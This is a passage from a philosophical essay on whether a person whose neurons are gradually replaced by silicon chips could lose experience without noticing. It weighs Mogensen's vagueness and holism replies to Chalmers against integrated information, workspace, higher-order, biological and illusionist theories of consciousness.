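No one can name the replacement that ended experience, either. A claim is true only if it is true on every cut-off, and the claim that a patient was conscious with exactly 50 billion chips but not with one more is true on only one. The claim that some replacement ended experience, however, is true on all of them. Supervaluationists therefore have to accept that there was a last conscious stage, even though it is not true of any particular stage that it was the last. People who find this hard to accept may feel that the view still implies that consciousness disappears suddenly.

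Joe insists that he is definitely conscious, which isn't true. Mogensen doesn't see this as a problem, since Robot makes the same claim with less justification. He adds that the evidence for the accuracy principle comes from people who are definitely conscious. There is no agreed example of borderline consciousness, so no one has observed that borderline conscious people know they are borderline.

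### Whether consciousness can be borderline

Many philosophers think there could be no such people. Mogensen lists Chalmers, Searle, Colin McGinn and Michael Tye among those who have the intuition that any creature either is conscious or isn't. The intuition is easy to share, because even a pain so slight that a person hardly cares about it is definitely a pain.

In *Borderline consciousness* (2023), Schwitzgebel defends the idea of borderline cases, in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that someone has any experience at all. People might confuse this with having an experience whose content is vague. For example, a person can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. Her image is vague, but she definitely has it.

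We don't seem able to imagine borderline consciousness from the inside, because whatever we imagine is an experience, however dim. But we would expect to fail at this whether or not borderline cases exist. We can't imagine being a stone from the inside either, and that doesn't show that there are no stones. So the failure is weak evidence against borderline consciousness.

Evolution provides some evidence that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Nervous systems developed by small steps, and Godfrey-Smith argues that if materialism is true, experience must have arisen gradually too, with stages at which it was partly present and partly absent. He doesn't think this commits him to calling plants or bacteria conscious, just as saying that height comes in degrees doesn't commit anyone to calling many more people tall. Mogensen finds it incredible that there was a sharp boundary between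 unconscious and conscious life. He thinks that rejecting both a sharp boundary and borderline cases leaves only extreme options, such as panpsychism, on which even the simplest things have some experience, or the view that nothing has any.

This may leave out a less extreme option. Consciousness could have a sharp beginning but start at an extremely low level, like water in a bath when someone turns on the tap. The bath stops being empty at an exact moment, but nothing dramatic happens then. Chalmers could say that experience began this way among our distant ancestors, without a jump or a borderline case. So evolution supports gradual change more clearly than it supports indeterminacy.

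Mogensen's better argument is that opponents of biological theories can't simply assume that consciousness has sharp boundaries. "Brain activity" is a vague term, so anyone who thinks that consciousness is a kind of brain activity should expect it to have borderline cases, at least if supervaluationists are right about vagueness. Insisting that it has none is close to assuming that biological theories are false.

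Still, the comparison with the statue is uncomfortable. A dealer who is asked whether the half-gold statue is really a bronze can say how much of each metal it contains, and there is nothing else to find out. A patient who asks whether she will still see her daughter's face after the next operation seems to want to know more than the proportions of neurons and silicon. If experience is brain activity, there is nothing more for her to know. Chalmers doesn't accept that identity, so he has little reason to accept the comparison. A biological theorist who accepts the comparison has to believe that there is sometimes no fact about whether a screaming person feels pain.

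### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Epistemicists reject truth-value gaps. They hold that every vague word has an exact boundary, though no one can know where it is. On their view, replacing one particular neuron with a chip turns brain activity into something else, just as removing one particular grain turns a heap into something else. A biological theorist who is also an epistemicist must therefore accept that vivid experience disappears at a single step. Mogensen thinks such a theorist need not be embarrassed by this.

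He imagines writing the same sentence over and over in pencil, pressing less hard each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The sentence is about a person wearing bright yellow socks. The writing gets paler down the page, but it describes the socks as bright yellow for as long as it can be read, and after that it describes nothing.

The pencil marks are the vehicle that carries the description, and the bright yellow socks are part of its content. Mogensen suggests that experiences have vehicles and contents too. An experience of a red shirt, for example, represents the shirt as bright red. If replacing neurons degrades the vehicle without changing the content, Joe sees the shirts exactly as Dave does. At some late stage, one more replacement leaves too little of the vehicle to carry any content, and Joe goes from seeing bright red to seeing nothing.

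This makes the loss sudden but not mysterious. The pencil marks fade gradually, and it's easy to see why the description doesn't get paler with them. It also reduces the arbitrariness that Chalmers objected to, because some mark has to be the last one dark enough to read. The analogy doesn't explain why neurons can carry experience when chips can't, but a biological theorist already believes that this is so.

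Joe would not notice the vehicle decaying because people mostly notice what their experiences represent. Someone who tries to attend to her experience of a blue sky ends up attending to the blue of the sky. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, and Mogensen traces the idea back at least to G. E. Moore in 1903. Mogensen relies only on a weak version, which says that noticing other features of an experience is rare or difficult. Joe's judgement that the shirts look bright red to him is then correct, and if he fails to notice that the vehicle has decayed, that is no more puzzling than people never noticing their neurons.

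The idea is most convincing for sight. It is less clear that the strength of a throbbing headache lies entirely in what the headache represents. If part of its strength belongs to the vehicle, a worn vehicle might make the headache hurt less. Joe would then be overrating his pain, even though the strength of a pain is easier to notice than most features of experience. Mogensen can say that the pain represents a strong disturbance in the head, and that this content stays the same to the end, but it is disputed whether that fully captures how much a headache hurts.

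### Less experience of the same quality

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, proposed in 2006 that Dave and Joe have experiences of the same quality but in different quantities. He meant "quantity" in the sense that two people with the same headache have more pain between them than one person has alone. If so, Joe's headache might throb exactly as Dave's does, though there would be only half as much of it, and Joe would be right about how his head felt.

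It is hard to know what half a headache in this sense would be. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, defend the possibility of cases between zero conscious subjects and one, and list Bostrom's view as similar. Mogensen distinguishes Bostrom's view from his own. He proposes that "Joe is conscious" is less true than "Dave is conscious", not that there is less experience in Joe's head.

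Mogensen objects that Bostrom's proposal doesn't explain how the series ends. If reducing the quantity always preserves the quality, Robot must have the same vivid experience as Dave, only less of it. If the quality instead lasts until the final replacement, it then disappears suddenly, and Bostrom doesn't challenge Chalmers's reasons for rejecting sudden disappearance.

The second possibility may be easier to accept than Mogensen implies. If the quantity of experience is proportional to the number of living neurons, and there are 100 billion at the start, the last replacement removes only one hundred-billionth of the original quantity. Chalmers found sudden disappearance implausible because a tiny cause would wipe out an entire field of experience, but here the loss would be tiny too. However, we would have to believe that a person with one living neuron left could have a headache that throbbed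 as badly as ever, with only one hundred-billionth of the original quantity of experience. Few people who doubt that silicon can feel would find that easier to believe than Joe's mistake.

### Replacing only the visual areas

In the cases so far, the surgeons might be replacing neurons at random. Mogensen also tests his proposals against a case where the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first, which is the most natural case for Chalmers to use in reply. If the patient heard the crowd but saw nothing, he would still clearly be conscious, because the parts of his brain that deal with sound and pain are still made entirely of neurons, yet he would be certain that he could see.

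The handwriting analogy has the same problem. Pressing less hard makes the whole sentence fainter, but erasing only the words for the colour would leave the other words perfectly legible. Similarly, replacing only the visual neurons might remove the visual part of an experience and leave the rest intact.

Mogensen therefore has to deny that the patient has Dave's experience without the visual part. He does so by adopting a form of holism, the view that a whole comes before its parts. A person at a basketball game has many experiences at once, such as a sound, a smell and a pain, and together they make up one total experience. According to Mogensen's version of phenomenal holism, each part is conscious only because it belongs to a total experience.

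He then adds two identity claims that a biological theorist would naturally accept. The total experience is a pattern of activity that spans the brain and ties its regions together, and the particular experiences are parts of that pattern. It follows that activity in the hearing and pain regions is conscious only if the overall pattern it belongs to counts as brain activity.

On this view, if most of the bus driver's brain is still made of neurons, her overall pattern may definitely count as brain activity, even though her visual areas are silicon. She then has her original experience in full, and red lights look as red to her as ever. If so much of her brain is silicon that the pattern definitely doesn't count, she neither sees nor hears anything, and a toothache doesn't hurt even if every neuron involved in it is alive. In between, it is indeterminate whether she has any experience. She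 never hears the engine while falsely believing that she sees the road.

Mogensen explains that holism does not have the absurd implication that a stroke which destroyed the visual areas would also take away a person's hearing. After such a stroke, the remaining neurons form an overall pattern that contains no visual information, and all of it is brain activity. The driver's chips, however, still contribute visual information to her overall pattern, so the question whether that pattern counts as brain activity concerns all of it, including the activity in the silicon.

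The main argument for phenomenal holism is that it explains why a person's experiences at any moment belong together. When Dave hears a sound, notices a smell and has a headache, he has all three within one experience, unlike three strangers who have one each. Godfrey-Smith similarly describes a driver thinking about tomorrow's plans. The road, the hardness of the seat and the driver's mood all contribute to how it feels to be driving, and Godfrey-Smith takes this whole profile to be the basic unit of experience. He offers this as a report of what he observes, and admits that he might instead be switching quickly between one thing and another.

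Mogensen needs evidence that a part of an experience couldn't be conscious without the whole, but these observations suggest only that the parts occur together. The voices in a choir blend into a single sound, though each singer could sing alone. Holism would explain why experiences are unified, but so could something that joined independently conscious parts.

Even if every conscious part has to belong to some whole, the patient's remaining neurons may form a smaller, entirely living whole, because they still connect his hearing, smell and pain with one another. If recordings replaced the basses in a choir, most people would say that the remaining singers were still a choir. To rule this out, Mogensen has to say that the living part of the brain doesn't count as a separate whole while it belongs to a larger pattern that includes the chips. His explanation of the stroke case implies this,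 but phenomenal holism alone doesn't.

Mogensen acknowledges that holism is controversial. An opponent of biological theories can reject it without begging the question, which isn't true of vague boundaries. But Chalmers would have difficulty rejecting holism, because he and Tim Bayne defended a version of it in 2003, and he still accepts it with some qualifications. Others reject holism because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, but Mogensen replies that this view also weakens the accuracy principle. He allows that some philosophers may have other grounds for rejecting holism, which Chalmers's supporters could use.

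The neurologist who is 60 per cent confident that silicon feels nothing can now consider a third possibility besides sudden disappearance and a mistaken Joe. The inequality becomes

P(upload unconscious) ≤ P(sudden disappearance) + P(mistaken Joe) + P(indeterminate middle).

If she keeps her original 2 per cent for sudden disappearance and 5 per cent for a mistaken Joe, she must give the indeterminate middle at least 53 per cent. If the handwriting analogy persuades her, she could raise her 2 per cent instead. But both proposals require holism to be true despite the case of the visual areas, so however she divides the 53 per cent between them, she must be at least that confident in holism.

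## What theories of consciousness predict for a half-uploaded person

Scientific theories of consciousness try to identify the brain processes that produce experience, so we can apply each one to a half-uploaded person. The first question is whether her experience would change while her brain's functional organization stayed the same. If it would, the second is whether she could be conscious and badly wrong about her own experience.

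Researchers developed most of these theories to explain living brains, so a theory may correctly identify the process that makes people conscious and still leave open whether chips could carry it out. Its prediction for a partial upload then depends on whether its supporters add that the process has to happen in neurons.

### Broadcasting, and thoughts about one's own mind

According to global workspace theory, many specialized processes in the brain work at the same time without consciousness. They compete for access to a system with limited capacity, and an experience occurs when information gains access and the brain broadcasts it widely. For example, when a bus driver consciously sees a red light, the information that it is red reaches the systems that control her foot, store memories and choose her words.

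If chips replace half her neurons, the same information still gets selected for broadcast and reaches the same systems. So if broadcasting is enough for experience, red lights look as vivid to her as ever. Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist who helped develop the theory, argues that computers could in principle simulate the relevant brain structure. Mogensen quotes him as seeing "no reason why they would not lead to an artificial consciousness".

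The theory also makes a mistake like Joe's unlikely, because the systems that judge experience are among those that receive the broadcast. For a light to look pale pink to the driver while she judged it bright red, the broadcast would have to represent the light as pale pink and her judging systems would have to misread it every time. That would be a functional fault of a kind that perfect chips don't introduce.

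But someone can accept that broadcasting produces experience in people and deny that broadcasting among chips would do the same. Mogensen takes this position in his biological theory, which takes its brain-wide pattern of activity from Dehaene. Workspace theory also fits well with his holism, though he notes that the philosopher Geoffrey Lee thinks one can accept workspace theory and reject holism.

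Higher-order theories explain consciousness in terms of how a mind represents its own states. A tired driver may steer round a bend without being aware of seeing it. According to the philosopher David Rosenthal, her seeing becomes conscious when she has a suitable thought that she is seeing the bend. This higher-order thought is usually not conscious itself. If such thoughts are defined by their causes and effects, then a partial upload that preserves those causes and effects has the same higher-order thoughts as the original person, and so the same experiences.

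Rosenthal's version leaves little room for Joe's mistake, even if the visual areas malfunction. Suppose the driver's visual areas carry only a weak signal for pink, but her higher-order thought represents her as seeing bright red. On his view, she then has the experience of seeing bright red, so she is right about how the light looks to her and wrong only about the state of her visual areas. This resembles the extreme version of Schwitzgebel's model, in which only the introspection module's state matters.

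Block and others object that a higher-order thought could then produce a vivid experience even if the person had no visual state for it to be about. Some higher-order theorists avoid this problem by requiring both the thought and the state. Their version leaves more room for error, because a person could have the thought without the state and so believe she was having an experience that she lacked. But a perfect replacement preserves both, so this version doesn't predict fading either, unless its supporters add that only neurons can have such states or thoughts.

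### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT), which ties experience to how a system's physical parts affect one another. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) start from properties that they think every experience has, such as being a single whole with definite limits. They infer that the physical system responsible for an experience must also be a whole with definite limits, meaning that any division into separate groups would lose some of the ways its parts affect one another.

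A simplified example shows the idea. Two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and at each step each copies the other's previous state:

A(t+1) = B(t) and B(t+1) = A(t).

If someone cuts the connections between them, A's next state no longer depends on anything in the pair, and the chance of predicting it correctly from the pair falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Now suppose that each unit copies itself instead:

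A(t+1) = A(t) and B(t+1) = B(t).

If separating a set of units makes no difference, they were never one system. Integrated information theory (IIT) measures how integrated a set is with a quantity called φₛ. Among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest φₛ is conscious, and this set is called a complex. Another quantity, Φ, sums up the causal structure within the complex and corresponds to how much consciousness it has.

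In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the theory to a system of four on-off units and a simple 117-unit computer that simulated it. Four registers in the computer stored the states of the simulated units, a shared circuit combined these with stored rules to work out the next states, and a clock controlled when the registers changed. The computer needed eight updates to simulate one step, but it reproduced the original system's sequence of states.

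Marshall and colleagues report that the original four units formed a single complex with a high Φ for a system of four units. The computer as a whole had a φₛ of zero and broke down into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers had the computer simulate a second system with a very different causal structure, the computer's own causal structure stayed much the same.

Chalmers could say that this computer has the same organization as the four units. He could pair each unit with the register that stores its simulated state and point out that, taken eight updates at a time, the registers follow the same rules as the units. IIT's developers reply that the registers don't affect one another as the original units do, because their influence passes through shared bottlenecks. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that causal power in IIT depends on physical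 connections, regardless of what program runs on them. It adds that Chalmers has publicly asked why, according to IIT, computers of this design could not be conscious.

IIT also allows for a case closer to Joe's, in which a system stays conscious but has less experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small systems that count coins in the same way and go through equivalent sequences of overall states. Two of them have the same φₛ, so they are equally unified, but one has a much lower Φ and a different causal structure. If IIT is correct, these two have different amounts and kinds of experience.

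### Which chips would matter

IIT's prediction for the schoolteacher therefore depends on how her surgeons upload her brain. Suppose they replace each neuron with its own chip and physically connect the chip to the same neighbours. *What we are is more than what we do* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2021) says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. With this procedure, she might lose none of her consciousness.

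The surgeons might instead use the version of nanotransfer that sends the processing to an external computer by radio. If one conventional computer does the work of millions of neurons, its shared processor and memory replace their separate connections. IIT then predicts that her experience will decline, though she will report that it hasn't.

The prediction covers conventional "von Neumann" computers, which keep instructions and data in memory and fetch them for processing. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether quantum computers or neuromorphic chips could be conscious, and they plan to analyse a model of a neuromorphic chip. These chips process information in parallel, more like neurons do. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) cites a 2015 paper by Tononi for the view that a neuromorphic silicon computer could be conscious.

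Under IIT, giving every neuron its own chip may still not be enough to preserve consciousness. The theory requires a large unit, such as a neuron or a chip, to have integrated causal power of its own before it can count as one part of a complex. Even if it sends all the right signals, a chip that computes its neuron's responses with a tiny conventional processor might fail this requirement because of how it is arranged inside, not because it is made of silicon.

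Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, applies IIT to the radio version of gradual replacement. He stipulates that the computer takes over the connections between simulated neurons as well as the neurons, because otherwise the physical feedback that IIT requires might survive. He infers that Φ would fall gradually, so consciousness would fade.

The rule about complexes also allows abrupt losses of experience. Suppose, for illustration, that φₛ is 10 for the whole conscious part of the bus driver's brain and 7 for the same part without her visual areas. As surgeons transfer her visual areas to a computer, the value for the whole falls gradually to just below 7, while the value for the rest stays at 7. At that point, the rest becomes the complex, which no longer includes her visual areas. She still hears the engine, but her visual experience suddenly disappears,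 and she mistakenly says that she can still see the road.

A replacement could also split consciousness. If a computer took over the fibres that connect the two halves of her brain, each half might form a complex of its own. There would then be two conscious subjects, but the driver would still say "I" as if there were one.

If engineers moved a finished upload from a conventional computer to chips with the right causal structure, IIT implies that her experience would return, but she would say that she hadn't noticed any difference.

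### Whether IIT can explain self-knowledge

Proponents of IIT accept that function and experience can be separated, which Chalmers finds implausible. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, according to IIT, a computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in our brains, without reproducing our experience. Marshall and colleagues suggest that function and experience go together in humans because of evolutionary pressure.

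A plausible version of the evolutionary explanation is that brains have limited space and energy, so evolution favoured compact, integrated wiring. Albantakis and Tononi point out that a system can in principle perform any computation without feedback, which IIT requires for consciousness, but that doing so may not be practical. This account would explain why humans have a high Φ and why we can't assume that computers do, but not why people's judgements about their experience should be correct.

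Shanahan presses this point by imagining that surgeons secretly upload Tononi. This "Twin Tononi" still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan showing that his brain is a digital simulation. He can doubt the scan, deny that he is conscious or stop objecting to functionalism, and Shanahan expects him to stop objecting.

The twin may well give up IIT, but a forged scan could persuade the original Tononi to do the same. If IIT is true, the original would be giving up a correct theory because of false information about his brain. So the twin's change of mind is evidence of how a man like Tononi would respond to the scan, but very little evidence of whether the twin is conscious.

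Shanahan also imagines offering Tononi 10,000 dollars to be turned into his simulated twin, tortured, and turned back with no memory of it. According to IIT nobody would feel the pain, yet Shanahan doubts that even a committed supporter would agree. That is probably true, but a supporter can refuse without secretly rejecting the theory. Suppose he is 95 per cent sure that the twin would feel nothing, and would want a million dollars to undergo the torture if it were real. The remaining 5 per cent gives the procedure an expected cost of

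0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 dollars,

which is five times what Shanahan is offering.

Shanahan's question about how Tononi knows that he is conscious is harder to answer. Shanahan describes a machine that, according to IIT, could know it was conscious because it calculates its own Φ. A version of the machine with low Φ would examine its own hardware and correctly report that it was not conscious. But people don't decide that they are in pain by calculating anything about their brains. Tononi and his twin make the same claim through matching chains of cause and effect, and Shanahan argues that neither man's Φ plays any part in those chains.

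A supporter of IIT can answer that something can be a cause without being a number that anyone calculates. If experience is the causal structure of the brain's main complex, that structure helps to produce what Tononi says, while something else produces the same words in his twin. As with the doorbell, it could then be no coincidence that Tononi's report is accurate, though he still couldn't tell from his own judgements that he wasn't the twin.

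### Theories that appeal to biology

The main biological theorists disagree about what silicon lacks, and so about whether there could be someone like Joe, a half-uploaded person whose experience has faded without his knowing it. Searle doesn't specify which of the brain's causal powers produce experience, so he can allow that silicon might have them too. His view implies that experience could fade while behaviour stayed the same, but not that this would happen with any particular chip.

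Godfrey-Smith doubts that chips could match the workings of living cells closely enough to make a perfect duplicate, so he doesn't have to accept that there could be one whose experience has faded. He can expect the experience of a real partly uploaded person to change only as her brain begins to work differently.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects consciousness with life in another way. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he questions whether the right computation is enough for consciousness. In a passage quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, he connects emotion, mood and the basic feeling of being alive with the brain's predictions about the state of the body. The brain uses these predictions to keep the body in good condition, and Seth thinks they are rooted in our nature as living systems that continually regenerate themselves.

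The schoolteacher is an awkward case for this view, because gradual uploading replaces her neurons but leaves her body alive. Her chips still predict her heartbeat and blood pressure, and she still has to eat. If consciousness depends on regulating a living body, she may still have everything she needs to be conscious. If the parts that make the predictions must also keep themselves alive, her experience may decline as chips replace her neurons, and she could then be mistaken about it. Seth could avoid that result as Godfrey-Smith does, by doubting that perfect replacement parts are possible.

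Block's view more clearly implies that someone like Joe could exist. According to the blog post *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine*, Block thinks consciousness may require biological processes below the level of computation, such as electrochemical processing. Two systems could do the same computation through different processes, just as one lift might have a hydraulic brake and another an electric one. Silicon chips could therefore do the same computing as neurons but lack the process that consciousness requires. This allows Block to accept that Joe is mistaken and attribute the mistake to faulty introspection.

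Seth, Block and Tononi nevertheless agree about AI in their joint *Nature* article, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, which *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites. They would have more trouble agreeing about the schoolteacher. If each of her neurons were replaced by its own chip with the right causal structure, Tononi's theory would imply that she was still fully conscious, but Block would have reason to doubt it because the electrochemical processes would be gone.

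### Experience without access

Some theories allow that even a person with a fully biological brain could be wrong about her own experience. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, visual experience occurs when signals loop between areas at the back of the brain. The rest of the brain doesn't have to be involved, so a person could have an experience that never reached the systems she uses to judge or report it.

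Block defends a similar view with an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly flashed three rows of four letters. People could name only about four of the twelve. But if a tone just after the flash told them which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters. They didn't know in advance which row the tone would indicate, so they must have kept about three-quarters of every row for a moment, or

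3/4 × 12 = 9 letters.

Block thinks that people consciously see nearly all the letters in detail but can get only about four into the system that supports reasoning and speech. His critics reply that the brain may store the other letters unconsciously until the tone draws attention to them. Alternatively, people may experience only a vague array of letter-like shapes. Sperling's results fit all three accounts, because all three predict that people can report the same number of letters.

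Mogensen's point that local theories weaken the accuracy principle therefore needs no assumption about silicon. It also lets a biological theorist resist Chalmers's argument without accepting holism. If local activity in living visual areas is enough for visual experience, replacing those areas may leave the driver without visual experience but still believing she has it. However, she already knows from ordinary vision not to expect introspection to have access to everything.

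Still, Sperling's subjects know they saw more letters than they can name, whereas Joe doesn't know that anything is wrong. Local theories make his mistake easier to understand by locating experience and judgement in different parts of the brain, but they don't show that a healthy person's judgements are ever that wrong.

These theories also don't imply on their own that experience would fade. Silicon visual areas would have the same looping signals as living ones, so if those signals are enough for experience, the driver would keep her visual experience. She would lose it only if the signals had to run through neurons. Block believes they do, but for reasons separate from these theories.

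### If there are no felt qualities to lose

Illusionists reject the assumption, shared by Chalmers and most of his opponents, that there are felt qualities to lose. According to the philosopher Keith Frankish, people merely represent some of their brain states as having private, nonphysical qualities.

An illusionist accepts that Dave hears the crowd, that his head hurts and that he wants it to stop, but she denies that these states have a further felt quality that could fade while everything else stayed the same. If functional organization produces the illusion of such a quality, then Dave, Joe and Robot all have the illusion to the same degree. On her view, Joe can't have lost any of the felt quality of Dave's headache, because Dave's headache never had it.

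This removes the mismatch that worried Chalmers, but it makes everyone mistaken. If Dave believes that his headache has a private quality beyond its physical and functional properties, he is as wrong as Joe. The accuracy principle then fails even for healthy people with living brains, at least for beliefs about the nature of experience. It may still hold for simpler judgements, such as Dave's judgement that his headache is getting worse, if those judgements are about states that exist.

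Many people find illusionism harder to believe than any claim about partial uploads, because the felt quality of a headache seems beyond doubt. Illusionists expect this reaction, since a convincing illusion would produce it. But the reaction isn't strong evidence for illusionism, because people would also have it if felt qualities were real.

### The answers compared

In the table, "functional" means that the right pattern of causes and effects is enough, whatever carries it out.

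| Theory | Would experience change while function stayed the same? | Could the person be conscious and badly wrong as a result? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace, functional version | No | No |
| Global workspace, with neurons required | Yes, perhaps with no definite point of loss | Not if Mogensen's holism is right |
| Higher-order, functional version | No | No |
| IIT, suitable chip for each neuron | Probably not | No |
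| IIT, conventional computer | Yes | Yes |
| Searle | Possibly | Yes, unless she inwardly notices the loss |
| Godfrey-Smith | He doubts that function could stay the same | Not in the way Joe is |
| Seth | Perhaps, if the parts that regulate the body must be alive | Perhaps |
| Block | Yes | Yes |
| Local theories, functional version | No | No, though ordinary people may have experiences they can't report |
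| Illusionism | There are no felt qualities to change | Joe is no more mistaken than Dave |

### What experiments on living brains can decide

Supporters of rival theories have begun to test them in adversarial collaborations, in which the two sides agree in advance on an experiment and what each theory predicts. The Cogitate Consortium published the best-known results in *Nature* in 2025. The consortium compared IIT with global workspace theory by recording brain activity in 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for different lengths of time.

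IIT's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this lasting synchrony. Supporters of workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly absent. Each theory also made some successful predictions, so the experiment did not rule out either.

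Results like these can indirectly affect what we should expect for a partial upload. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the outcome of the dispute between IIT and functionalism will depend on how well each explains human consciousness, not on how sophisticated machines become. If IIT explained human consciousness much better than its rivals, we would have a reason to take its prediction about conventional computers seriously.

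But experiments of this kind can't separate two versions of a theory that differ only about silicon. Suppose a neuroscientist gives the functional version of workspace theory a probability of 30 per cent and the version that requires neurons 10 per cent. Both predict the same activity in a living brain. If a failed prediction halves the weight she gives each of them, the ratio between them is still

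15 : 5 = 3 : 1.

She may have less confidence in workspace theory, but she has learned nothing about whether a workspace made of chips would be conscious.

One of IIT's predictions comes closer to separating function from experience in a living brain. Marshall and colleagues say that silent neurons contribute to consciousness if they could fire, but not if scientists have prevented them from firing. Suppose scientists disable some neurons that were going to stay silent for the next second anyway. Every other neuron behaves as it would have, so the person says the same things during that second, but IIT implies that her experience may differ. To confirm this, the scientists would need evidence that didn't depend on what she said or did.

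A clinical test based on similar ideas has the same limitation. Doctors can apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and measure the complexity of its electrical response. According to Marshall and colleagues, this score reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious people, including during sleep and anaesthesia. Doctors trust the score because it agrees with what people report in clear cases. If chips reproduced the electrical response of living neurons, a half-uploaded patient would get the same score as before, whether or not her experience had faded.
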